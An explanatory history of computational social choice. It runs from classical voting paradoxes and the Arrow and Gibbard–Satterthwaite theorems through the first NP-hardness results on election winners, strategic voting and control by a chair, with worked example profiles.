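# How computational social choice became a field: computer science, economics and political science, 1989 to 2026

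## Social choice theory before computer science

Computational social choice uses the methods of computer science to study collective decisions. Its researchers ask, for example, how much computing it takes to find the winner of an election or to divide goods fairly. They also apply the theory of collective decisions to software, such as groups of programs that must agree on a joint plan. The field formed in the early 2000s, after a few forerunners in the late 1980s, and took its name in 2006. Most of its vocabulary came from social choice theory, an older discipline that uses mathematics to study how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

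Three candidates and eleven voters are enough to show why such a discipline exists. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, the opening chapter of the 2016 *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, simplify an example that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, described in 1788. Each voter ranks Peter, Paul and James. The list of all the voters' rankings is the profile:

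| Number of voters | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Peter | Paul | Paul | James |
| Second choice | Paul | James | Peter | Peter |
| Third choice | James | Peter | James | Paul |

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one or more winners. Under plurality, the candidate with the most first places wins. Here Paul wins with five, against Peter's four and James's two. The French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda thought plurality was a poor rule and proposed another in 1770. Under his rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate that voter ranks lower, so here a first place earns two points and a second place one. Paul wins again, with 4·1 + 3·2 + 2·2 + 2·0 = 14 points. Peter has 12 and James 7.

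Six of the eleven voters rank Peter above Paul, and six rank Peter above James. Peter is therefore the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other in one-to-one majority contests, but neither plurality nor Borda elects him. Copeland's rule does elect him. It gives each candidate a point for every one-to-one contest won and some fixed fraction, often half, for a tie, so Peter scores two, Paul one and James none. A Condorcet winner always wins under Copeland's rule, because every other candidate loses at least one contest.

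Condorcet took examples like this as a reason to reject Borda's rule. There is something to say for Paul all the same, who has more first places than Peter and fewer last places. But suppose one sides with Condorcet, and two more voters turn up who both rank James first, Peter second and Paul third. Peter now beats Paul by 8 to 5, Paul beats James by 9 to 4, and James beats Peter by 7 to 6. The majorities run in a circle. Whomever the group elects, a majority would rather have had some other particular candidate, although every single voter has a perfectly orderly ranking. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it leaves the three rules in different states:

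| Rule | Eleven voters | Thirteen voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Paul 5, Peter 4, James 2 | Paul 5, Peter 4, James 4 |
| Borda | Paul 14, Peter 12, James 7 | Paul 14, Peter 14, James 11 |
| Copeland | Peter 2, Paul 1, James 0 | one point each |

### Arrow's theorem

For a long time the subject consisted of people who proposed rules and other people who found awkward examples for them. In the nineteenth century Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, was still designing a rule for elections without a Condorcet winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1951), in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, went about it differently. He considered every procedure that accepts any profile whatever and returns a single ranking of the candidates, ties permitted. Then he asked for three axioms, an axiom being a precisely stated property that a good decision procedure ought to have:

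- Pareto condition: if every voter ranks one candidate above another, so does the group ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of two candidates depends only on how each voter orders those two, and not on where anyone places a third.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group ranking always copies, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no such procedure satisfies all three conditions. He called this the "general possibility" theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), but most later writers call it his impossibility theorem.

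Ranking candidates by first places violates independence. In the eleven-voter election above, this method puts Paul ahead of Peter. If the two voters who put James first move Peter to the top, Peter leads Paul by six first places to five and the group's order flips, even though both voters already preferred Peter to Paul. Comparing each pair of candidates by majority satisfies both the Pareto condition and independence, but with thirteen voters it yields a circle, which is not a ranking. With only two candidates, majority rule meets every condition.

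Arrow's theorem changed the subject because he had built a framework for reasoning about all possible rules at once, whereas earlier writers had invented or criticised rules one by one. A later result, which bears on Borda's dispute with Condorcet, shows that no scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner. A scoring rule awards fixed points for each position on a ballot, never more for a lower position, and more for the first than for the last. Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules. Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss (2012), in *Computational Social Choice*, reproduce a seventeen-voter profile by Peter Fishburn that proves the result. Six voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* in that order, three rank *c*, *a*, *b*, four rank *b*, *a*, *c* and four rank *b*, *c*, *a*. Candidate *a* is the Condorcet winner, beating *b* by 9 to 8 and *c* by 10 to 7. With three candidates, any scoring rule can be rescaled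 to give one point for a first place, *s* for a second and none for a last, with *s* between 0 and 1. Then *a* scores 6 + 7*s* and *b* scores 8 + 6*s*, which is always more.

Scoring rules do have an advantage. If two districts vote separately and some candidates win in both, exactly those candidates should win when the districts pool their ballots. John Smith and H. Peyton Young showed independently that, among rules that treat voters alike and candidates alike and meet a mild technical condition, only scoring rules have this property. Fishburn's profile shows that no scoring rule always elects a Condorcet winner, so no rule that meets those basic conditions can both have this property and always elect a Condorcet winner. Choosing between Borda and Condorcet therefore means deciding which property to give up. Much of the work after Arrow consists of similar results, which prove either that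 no rule satisfies a given set of axioms or that only one rule or family of rules does.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone votes honestly. In AD 105 Pliny the Younger, a Roman senator, reported a case that shows how tactics can change the outcome of a vote. The senate had to acquit, banish or execute some prisoners. Acquittal had the most supporters but no majority. An advocate of execution withdrew that proposal, its supporters switched to banishment, and banishment won. They could have achieved the same result in a three-way vote by pretending that banishment was their first choice.

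Manipulation is casting an insincere vote to get a result one prefers. Conitzer and Walsh (2016) use the word in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* as a technical term that implies no blame. In the thirteen-voter election, Paul and Peter tie on 14 points under Borda's rule. If ties go to Paul, a single voter can change the winner. When one of the four voters who rank Peter, Paul, James submits the ballot Peter, James, Paul instead, Paul drops to 13, James rises to 12, and Peter wins.

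Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no voting rule is immune to strategic voting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this for rules that don't involve chance in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. The theorem uses four terms. A voting rule is resolute if it always produces exactly one winner. It is non-imposing if every candidate wins under at least one profile. It is strategyproof if no voter, at any profile, can get a winner they like better by changing only their own ballot. It is dictatorial if there is one voter whose first choice always wins. According to the theorem, when there are three or more candidates, every resolute, non-imposing and strategyproof voting rule that accepts every possible profile is dictatorial.

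The theorem's result no longer holds if any one of its conditions is dropped. A majority vote between two fixed candidates is strategyproof, but nobody else can win. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also strategyproof, but the theorem covers only rules that don't use chance. The most studied way around the theorem is to restrict the preferences that voters may have. Suppose voters are choosing a tax rate from 20 to 60 per cent in steps of ten. Their preferences are called single-peaked if each voter has a favourite rate and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. If an odd number of voters are lined up by favourite rate, the favourite of the middle voter is the Condorcet winner. The middle voter and everyone further up the line prefer it to any lower rate, and they are more than half of the voters. The same argument works in reverse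 for higher rates. Choosing this rate is also strategyproof, because a voter who wants a higher rate can change the result only by naming a rate below the winner, which lowers it further. But nobody can oblige voters to have single-peaked preferences, and voters who weigh both economic and social questions often will not have them.

The theorem guarantees that some profile gives a voter an opportunity to manipulate the outcome, and the definition of manipulation allows that voter to know everyone else's ballot. It does not show how often such opportunities arise or how much work it takes to find one, and both questions turned out to matter.

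### Who did the work, and what they ignored

Economists and mathematicians did most of this work, together with political scientists and philosophers, and they published it in their own disciplines' journals. Gibbard's paper appeared in the economics journal *Econometrica* in July 1973. That September, the *American Political Science Review* published Richard Zeckhauser's *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, on a related topic. The field got its own journal, *Social Choice and Welfare*, in 1984.

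Brandt and colleagues point out that these authors all neglected the effort of working out a rule's result and did not notice that it could be prohibitive. Their definitions made this easy to overlook, because they treated a voting rule as a function that assigns a set of winners to each profile, without specifying how to find those winners. This omission causes no difficulty for the rules above. A clerk can count plurality votes in one pass through the ballots. Copeland's rule with a hundred candidates requires 4,950 one-to-one contests, which would be tedious to work out by hand but easy for a computer.

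Other voting rules, including Kemeny's, choose the ranking of the candidates that agrees best with the voters by some measure. Ten candidates can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. A machine that examined a billion rankings per second would need 77 years to check every ranking of twenty candidates. The rule might still be practical if there were a shortcut that avoided examining most of the rankings. Judging whether such a shortcut is likely to exist requires a theory of how hard problems are to solve, which computer scientists had been developing since the early 1970s.

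### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Alphabetizing a guest list meets this standard even with a clumsy method that compares every pair of names, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 names and about four times as many for 200. Trying every ranking of the candidates does not meet it, since adding a twenty-first candidate multiplies the work by 21. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time.

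NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check 300 proposed names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But for the general problem of finding such a group, where the group's size is part of the input, nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups.

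A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for all of them. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match is NP-complete, and it is in NP because a proposed colouring is easy to check. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of towns is NP-hard but not obviously in NP, because there is no known quick way to confirm that no other route is shorter than a proposed one.

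Researchers establish such facts by reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, colouring the map can be turned into a problem of timetabling exams at a school with three exam slots. Each country becomes an exam, and each border becomes a pupil who sits the exams of the two countries it separates. A timetable without clashes exists exactly when three colours suffice for the map. A fast method for timetabling would therefore give a fast method for map colouring, so timetabling must be at least as hard. To show that a new problem is hard, researchers translate a known hard problem into the new one, though it is easy to get this direction wrong.

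These results are evidence, not proof, that fast methods do not exist. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026; Fortnow believes that they differ but does not expect to see a proof. Either all of the tens of thousands of known NP-complete problems have fast methods or none does, so decades of failure on any one are evidence about the rest. NP-hardness also concerns the worst inputs, and particular instances may be easy. It does not imply that a problem needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a logical formula, needs time exponential in its number of variables. The new method is still far from polynomial. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that it does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because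 translating that problem into 3-SAT produces too many variables.

To apply this to voting, one has to translate a known hard problem into an election, for example by writing ballots so that a particular candidate wins exactly when the problem has a solution. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick published the first proofs of this kind in 1989.

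## The first complexity results on voting, 1987 to 1997

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick worked in the School of Industrial and Systems Engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. Industrial engineers often meet NP-hard problems when they schedule machines and plan delivery routes. On the Georgia Tech web page *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi explains that they viewed counting an election as an algorithm, so they naturally asked what computing resources it needs. They were giving talks on the subject by March 1987, and in 1989 *Social Choice and Welfare* published two of their papers in one volume. One dealt with how hard it is to compute the winner, the other with how hard it is to find an insincere vote that benefits the voter who casts it.

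### Dodgson's rule

Charles Dodgson proposed his rule in 1876, almost certainly without having read Condorcet, yet it elects the candidate who comes closest to being a Condorcet winner. A candidate's score is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring names on the ballots needed for that candidate to beat every other one-to-one, and the lowest score wins. In the earlier thirteen-voter election, Peter beats Paul by 8 to 5, Paul beats James by 9 to 4 and James beats Peter by 7 to 6. Peter needs one more vote against James, which any of the four voters who rank James, Peter, Paul can supply by swapping the first two names. Paul needs two more votes against Peter, and James needs three more against Paul, with one swap for each vote. The scores are 1, 2 and 3, so Peter wins.

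The calculation is easy here because the rival to overtake is always ranked immediately above the candidate. With many candidates, that rival may be several places higher, and the calculation involves choosing which ballots to raise the candidate on and by how many places. *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won the election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proved that winner determination, the problem of telling whether a given candidate has won, is NP-hard under Dodgson's rule.

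In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding the winner of a Dodgson election is NP-hard by translating a covering problem into ballots. Eight years later *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, by Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, used a similar translation that is easier to picture. Suppose an airline employs equal numbers of pilots, navigators and mechanics, and has a list of trios, one of each, who are willing to fly together. Deciding whether it can pick trios from the list so that everyone flies exactly once is NP-complete. In the election, the candidates are all the employees, an extra candidate *c* and some dummies. Each trio contributes one ballot, which ranks all the other employees first, then a dummy, the mechanic, the navigator, the pilot and *c*, in that order. Another set of ballots, one fewer than there are trios, has *c* on top, so every employee leads *c* by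 a single vote.

So *c* must gain a vote on every employee, which takes at least one swap each. To use only one swap per employee, *c* must never pass a dummy or pass the same employee twice. On the ballots where *c* can reach a mechanic without passing a dummy, the mechanic is three places above *c*. So *c* has to climb exactly three places on some ballots, and the trios on those ballots must include each employee exactly once. With ten people in each profession, *c* scores 30 if the airline can fill its planes. If it cannot, *c* scores 31, because *c* can always gain the votes it needs by climbing to the top of a single ballot, past 30 employees and one dummy. A fast method for computing Dodgson scores could therefore be used to solve the airline's problem.

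Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a candidate's score is at most *k* is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a list of swaps is quick to check. For the problem of deciding who wins, they proved only NP-hardness. A proof that a candidate has won must also show that no rival could win with fewer swaps, and nobody knew a short way to show that, so they left open whether the winner problem is in NP. If the number of candidates is fixed in advance, a polynomial-time method exists however many people vote, so the difficulty comes from having many candidates. Bartholdi still enjoys what he calls the "delicious paradox" that a candidate's term of office might expire before anyone can establish who won it.

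The same paper proposed a class of "impracticality theorems", which state that any fair voting scheme requires excessive computation, in the worst case, to find a winner. Copeland's rule is easy to compute, yet it treats voters alike and candidates alike and always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. The theorems therefore need a definition of "fair" with more conditions, such as the list H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick used in 1978 to single out Kemeny's rule.

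French researchers studied Kemeny's rule as the "median procedure", which looks for the ranking at the smallest total distance from the ballots. Jean-Pierre Barthélemy and Bernard Monjardet wrote about it in 1981 as a tool for sorting data into clusters as well as for combining votes. Olivier Hudry wrote a doctoral thesis in Paris in 1989 on the complexity of finding such rankings. In Germany, Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard Reinelt had published an algorithm in 1984 for the linear ordering problem, which is much the same problem stated without voters. The Atlanta group cited this work, spoke at Marseille in April 1988 and thanked Barthélemy for discussions. The idea that a group ranking might be very hard to compute thus had more than one origin, though the French and German researchers approached the problem mainly as a calculation to carry out.

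### A greedy procedure for insincere voters

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked how hard it is to find the profitable insincere votes that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees exist. They gave the manipulator every advantage, including full knowledge of the other ballots, so that any remaining difficulty would come from the voting rule itself. The problem is to decide whether, given those ballots and a favoured candidate *c*, the manipulator can cast a ballot that makes *c* a winner, counting a tie for first place as a win.

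For many rules a simple procedure answers it:

1. Put *c* at the top of the ballot.
2. Look for a candidate, among those not yet on the ballot, who could take the next free place without stopping *c* from winning.
3. If there is one, write that candidate in and go back to step 2. If there is none, stop, because no ballot elects *c*.

Suppose a group uses Borda's rule with four candidates, so that the places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Two voters have submitted *b*, *c*, *a*, *d* and *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*. This gives *b* six points, *a* and *c* three each and *d* none. The manipulator sincerely ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*. A sincere vote elects *b* by 8 to 6. The procedure builds a different ballot:

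| Place | Points | Candidates tried | Written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | none; *c* goes here by rule and reaches 6 | *c* |
| Second | 2 | *b* would reach 8, too many; *a* would reach 5 | *a* |
| Third | 1 | *b* would reach 7, too many; *d* would reach 1 | *d* |
| Fourth | 0 | *b* stays on 6 | *b* |

The vote *c*, *a*, *d*, *b* leaves *b* and *c* tied on 6 points. No ballot could do better, since *b* has 6 points from the other two voters and *c* cannot get more than 6. The manipulator could equally have put *d* second and *a* third. Any choice that passes the test will do, so the procedure never has to backtrack.

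The guarantee rests on two conditions. The rule must give every candidate a numerical score and elect whoever scores highest, and a candidate's score must not drop when the manipulator's ballot places the same candidates below them and perhaps some more. Suppose both conditions hold and the procedure gets stuck, although some ballot would elect *c*. Let *u* be the unplaced candidate ranked highest on that winning ballot, so that all the other unplaced candidates are below *u* there. If the manipulator now puts *u* in the next free place, only those other candidates are below *u*, so *u* scores no more than on the winning ballot. Since *c* is at the top, *c* scores no less. On the winning ballot *c* scored at least as high as *u*, so the same is true now, and the manipulator could have put *u* in that place, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure was stuck.

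With *n* candidates, the procedure computes at most about *n*² scores, so it runs in polynomial time whenever each score is quick to compute. The conditions hold for plurality, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and maximin, which scores candidates by their support in their worst one-to-one contest. Bartholdi and colleagues noted that mixing rules would not help against manipulation. For example, the same three steps work on a "baroque" score made of a third of the Borda count, a fifth of the Copeland score and two-sevenths of the maximin score.

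### Second-order Copeland

Second-order Copeland is computationally hard to manipulate. Copeland's rule often produces ties, and second-order Copeland breaks them by choosing the tied candidate whose defeated opponents have the largest total of Copeland scores. The method comes from chess, where the international chess federation and the United States Chess Federation broke ties in some tournaments by looking at whom the tied players had beaten.

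This violates the second condition. Suppose *c* and *x* tie for first place, *x* has beaten *q* but lost to *r*, and *c* has beaten *r* but lost to *q*. The other voters divide evenly between *q* and *r*. If the manipulator ranks *q* above *r*, *q* gains a victory and *x*'s tie-break total goes up by one. If the manipulator ranks *r* above *q*, *c*'s total goes up instead, although neither *c* nor *x* has moved on the ballot. A manipulator can no longer judge a candidate only by who is ranked below it, because the order of all the minor candidates also matters.

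Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this can make the problem NP-complete by starting from a version of satisfiability, the problem of assigning true or false to the variables of a logical formula so that the formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, such as "*x* or not *y* or *z*", which is false only if *x* is false, *y* true and *z* false. Each clause contains three different variables, and each variable occurs in exactly four clauses. The proof sets up a chess tournament in which everyone plays everyone. It has one player for each clause, a pair of players for each variable (one called *x*, the other not-*x*), the favourite *c*, and extra players used to adjust the scores. Every game has been played except the one between each *x* and its not-*x*.

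The extras ensure that *c* and all the clause players tie for first place, so the tie-break decides the winner. Each clause player is three tie-break points behind *c* and, among the variable players, has beaten only the three named in its clause. It therefore catches *c* only if all three win their last games. If not-*x* beats *x*, then *x* counts as true, and if *x* wins, it counts as false. A clause player then catches *c* exactly when all three parts of its clause are false, so *c* wins outright exactly when the results of the last games satisfy every clause.

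Bartholdi and colleagues then replaced the games with votes. They started with ballots in opposite pairs, so that every one-to-one contest was a tie, and arranged them so that any two candidates stood next to each other at the bottom of some ballot. Swapping the bottom two names on that ballot changes the margin between those candidates by two votes and leaves every other contest unchanged. They could therefore build any set of results, with every decided contest won by two votes. Because one more voter cannot overturn a two-vote lead, the manipulator can only break the ties between each *x* and its not-*x*, and can break each of them either way. A formula with thirty variables and forty clauses becomes an election with 1,302 candidates and about 1.7 million voters, in which the manipulator has over a billion ways to break the ties.

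The resulting theorem is consistent with Gibbard and Satterthwaite's. Second-order Copeland is easy to count, treats voters alike, respects unanimous preferences and always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. With a fixed order for breaking any remaining ties, it always produces a single winner, so it must be open to manipulation in some elections. But deciding whether a voter has an opportunity to manipulate is NP-complete. Bartholdi and colleagues compared this to cryptography, where deciphering should be easy for the recipient and hard for anyone else, and wanted voting methods to be "easy to use but hard to abuse". They conceded that a manipulator with few candidates could try every ballot (five candidates allow only 120), and that their theorem concerned the worst cases. Later critics pressed this second objection much harder.

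### The single transferable vote

The single transferable vote, unlike the chess rule second-order Copeland, is used to fill public offices. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has long elected its city council by a version of it. To fill a single seat, the rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the next name on each, until one candidate is left. Bartholdi and James Orlin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting* (1990) that it is NP-complete to decide whether some ballot would elect a favoured candidate, even when there is only one seat. The article appeared in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 1991.

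A seventeen-voter election shows why the greedy procedure is no use here:

| Number of voters | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | *a* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| Second choice | *b* | *a* | *c* | *a* |
| Third choice | *c* | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Candidate *c* has the fewest first places and is eliminated. Its five votes pass to *a*, who beats *b* by 11 to 6. Now suppose the two voters in the second column come to like *a* best and move *a* to the top. This leaves *b* with only four first places, so *b* is eliminated instead. Those four votes pass to *c*, who beats *a* by 9 to 8, so the extra support has made *a* lose. Conversely, if those two voters sincerely put *a* first, they can make *a* win by voting for *b*. The greedy procedure begins by putting the favourite on top, which under this rule can make the favourite lose.

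Reformers regard this failure, which theorists call non-monotonicity, as a serious fault of the single transferable vote. Bartholdi and Orlin also proved that recognising when an election suffers from it is NP-complete, and suggested that the fault might therefore seem less threatening, because it is hard to exploit. However, a candidate can still lose because of it without anyone planning it.

In *AI's War on Manipulation* (2010), Faliszewski and Procaccia counted only one other natural voting rule that researchers had shown to be computationally hard for a single voter to manipulate.

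### Control by the chair

In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) considered a chair who knows how everyone will vote and cannot change any ballots, but can decide who stands, who votes or in what order the votes take place. They credited the Finnish political scientist Hannu Nurmi with suggesting in 1984 "constructing a hierarchy reflecting the difficulty of benefiting from strategic behavior", and used complexity theory to build one. They called a rule immune to a kind of control if that control can never turn a loser into the sole winner, vulnerable if control is sometimes possible and opportunities for it are always easy to recognise, and resistant if recognising them is NP-hard.

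The circle among Peter, Paul and James lets a chair choose the winner if the thirteen voters decide by a series of majority votes, with each winner going on to face the next candidate. A chair who favours James puts Peter against Paul first. Peter wins and then loses to James. The chair can make Peter or Paul win in the same way by changing the order. In general, a chair can make a candidate win whenever chains of victories lead from that candidate to everyone else, and a computer can find such chains quickly.

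Adding candidates is another matter. One of the paper's proofs uses an election between the chair's favourite *c*, the front-runner *e* and a third candidate *d*, with five possible spoilers numbered 1 to 5. Thirteen voters always vote for *c*, twelve for *e* and fifteen for *d*. (The authors' illustration prints sixteen for *d*, but their general formula yields fifteen, and sixteen would leave *c* in a tie.) Nine more voters each like three particular spoilers best and *e* next. Finally, each spoiler has two devotees, one of whom falls back on *c* and the other on *e* if that spoiler does not stand. The votes for the three main candidates come out as follows:

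| Spoilers who stand | *c* | *e* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 26 | 15 |
| 2 and 5 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 and 2 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

The chair needs spoilers who together appeal to all nine voters who would otherwise support *e*. Spoilers 1 and 2 miss one of the nine, which leaves *e* tied with *c*. Adding a third spoiler would leave *c* tied with *d*, because every spoiler also takes a vote from *c*. Only spoilers 2 and 5 work. Finding a small set that contains at least one member of every group on a list is an NP-complete problem called hitting set, and the construction works for any such list.

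Bartholdi and colleagues ran the same comparison for six kinds of control under plurality and under what they called Condorcet voting, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise elects nobody. Control by partitioning means holding a preliminary vote among some of the candidates, or dividing the voters into two committees that each nominate a candidate.

| Control by | Plurality | Condorcet voting |
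|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | resistant | immune |
| Deleting or partitioning candidates | resistant | vulnerable |
| Adding, deleting or partitioning voters | vulnerable | resistant |

This pattern arises because, under plurality, an extra voter adds one vote to one candidate, whoever else votes, so the chair need only count each candidate's supporters. An extra candidate takes votes from several others, and how many it takes from each depends on who else is standing. Under Condorcet voting, changes to the candidates are simpler to handle than changes to the voters, because adding or removing a candidate does not alter the pairwise results among the others. A chair who may delete candidates can remove everyone who beats the preferred candidate, if the limit on deletions allows it. An extra voter affects every pairwise contest at once.

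No rule in the table resists everything, and the authors did not recommend either one. They proposed that voting schemes be routinely judged by complexity as well as by the older axioms. They also took NP-completeness to mean that a chair can do little better than brute-force search, which is more than it implies.

### Parallel access to NP

Bartholdi and colleagues had left open exactly how hard it is to determine the winner under Dodgson's rule. In 1997, the complexity theorists Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe proved that the problem is complete for "parallel access to NP".

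An NP oracle is a hypothetical device that immediately answers any yes-or-no question in NP. In their survey *Raising NP Lower Bounds to Parallel NP Lower Bounds*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe compare one way of using an oracle to the game of Twenty Questions, where each answer helps the player choose the next question. Parallel access is more restricted, because the program must write down all its questions before it sees any answer. The class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with parallel access to an NP oracle includes all of NP and seems to be larger.

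Dodgson's winner problem clearly belongs to this class. In an election with thirteen voters and three candidates, a candidate can climb at most two places on each ballot, so no score exceeds 26. For each candidate, the questions are whether the score is at most 0, at most 1, and so on up to 25. The program submits all 78 questions at once, then uses the answers to find the three scores and compare them. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the election.

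Proving that the problem is as hard as anything in the class took much more work. Klaus Wagner had shown in 1987 that it is enough to translate a question about odd and even numbers into the problem. Here the question is whether an odd number of airlines can fill their planes. There is an even number of airlines, each with its own staff and list of trios, lined up so that those that can fill their planes come first. In each airline's election, *c* has a known score if the airline succeeds and exactly one more if it fails. The airlines are then paired in order, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. If the number of successes is even, the two airlines in every pair both succeed or both fail. If it is odd, one pair consists of a success followed by a failure. Once the known scores are subtracted, the total for the second airlines minus the total for the first is 0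 if the number of successes is even and 1 if it is odd.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues then showed how to combine many elections into one whose Dodgson score is the sum of theirs, and how to merge two such elections so that the two totals are the scores of rival candidates in the same election. Comparing the rivals' scores shows whether the number was odd. Hemaspaandra and colleagues replaced the earlier reduction by Bartholdi and colleagues because it lacked the exact one-point gap that this argument needs.

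The winner problem is therefore not NP-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses to its lowest level, which most computer scientists think very unlikely. The result makes little practical difference to counting votes, because the problem was already known to be NP-hard. It mattered to complexity theorists because it gave parallel access to NP a natural complete problem. In *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity*, Hemaspaandra (2017) compares a class without such problems to a party that nobody attends. Parallel access to NP had many equivalent definitions and a part in several important theorems, but its known complete problems were artificial, such as asking whether an odd number of the formulas on a list are satisfiable. Dodgson had devised his rule for its own sake, about a century before the class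 was defined. Similar proofs followed for the rules of Kemeny and Young and for problems outside voting.

### Why the papers stayed isolated

Brandt and colleagues find only "a small number of isolated publications" between the first papers and the end of the 1990s. Bartholdi and colleagues had published in the social choice theorists' own journal, spoken at Yale, Purdue and Arizona, and thanked Michel Balinski, Salvador Barberà and Young, all prominent in the subject, for discussions. Lack of contact with the theorists therefore does not explain why so few papers followed.

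Part of the reason is that the results were so complete. The greedy procedure settled the case of a lone manipulator for most familiar rules, and two hardness proofs dealt with the most interesting exceptions. Faliszewski and Procaccia judge that these early papers almost exhausted that line of research. Going further required new questions, such as how groups might manipulate or how hard manipulation is in typical elections rather than the worst cases, and for years hardly anyone asked them. Researchers took even longer to return to election control. The University of Rochester had one of the most active groups, and the earliest paper on control among those selected for its project page, *Computational Social Choice Theory*, dates from 2005. Bartholdi and colleagues had submitted their own paper on control to *Econometrica* in 1987, but it came out in 1992 in *Mathematical and Computer Modelling*,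 a journal few economists would have read.

Readers were also divided by field. An economist who followed *Social Choice and Welfare* would have seen three of the four papers from the Bartholdi circle, but the sequel on Dodgson's rule appeared in the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, and at a conference on automata and programming languages. The problem it solved mattered mainly to complexity theorists. Neither economists nor computer scientists had much reason to hire or train students for work that combined the two fields, and no regular meeting brought the two groups together.

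Computer scientists also did not yet have many elections of their own to run. Lane Hemaspaandra looked through the contents of the 2003 conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, where the subject would later flourish, and found no mention of "social choice", "election" or any form of the word "vote". Trick, at least, returned to the subject in 2006, when he contributed *Small Binary Voting Trees* to the first workshop on computational social choice. The paper is about the rules that a group can carry out through a sequence of two-way votes.

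## Does computational difficulty protect elections?

Later researchers most eagerly took up these early papers' idea that computational hardness could protect elections from manipulation. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that under every reasonable rule for three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes gain by voting insincerely. But the voter first has to work out which insincere vote would help. If that is NP-hard, the argument runs, would-be manipulators will usually fail, so a group can accept a rule that is open to manipulation in theory. Brandt and colleagues wrote that computer science might make manipulation "so difficult that it can be neglected in practice".

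Faliszewski and Procaccia use an imaginary election to show why such protection would be desirable. A country chooses among *L*, *B* and *U* by Borda's rule. Of its 209 voters, 104 rank *L* > *B* > *U*, 98 rank *B* > *L* > *U*, and seven rank *U* > *B* > *L*.

| Who votes insincerely | *L* | *B* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 306 | 307 | 14 |
| Supporters of *L* | 306 | 203 | 118 |
| Supporters of *L* and supporters of *B* | 208 | 203 | 216 |

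If everyone votes honestly, *B* wins by one point. The supporters of *L* can make *L* win instead by moving *B* to the bottom of their ballots, below a candidate they like less. If the supporters of *B* also do this to *L*, the winner is *U*, whom 202 of the 209 voters like least.

The hardness results assume that manipulators know every other ballot and coordinate perfectly, so manipulation should be at least as hard for real voters. But Faliszewski and Procaccia caution that manipulators with less information or coordination may also settle for less, such as keeping out the worst candidate when they cannot work out how to elect a favourite.

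### Few candidates and weighted votes

The defence did not cover most public elections, because they have few candidates. Even the rules that are hard for a lone voter to manipulate, such as the single transferable vote, are hard to manipulate only when there are many candidates. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm began to study elections with few candidates, and in 2007 they published a full treatment with Jérôme Lang.

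They pointed out that if all votes count equally and the number of candidates is fixed, manipulation is computationally easy even for a coalition, because only the number of members casting each possible ballot matters. Ten manipulators have 3,003 combinations of ballots to try with three candidates and about 93 million with four. The number of combinations rises steeply as candidates are added, but for a fixed number of candidates it grows only as a fixed power of the coalition's size.

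When votes have different weights, it matters who casts which ballot. Shareholders, for example, vote in proportion to their shares, and American states have different numbers of votes in the electoral college. Together, ten manipulators with different weights can rank three candidates in about 60 million ways, and each additional manipulator multiplies that number by six.
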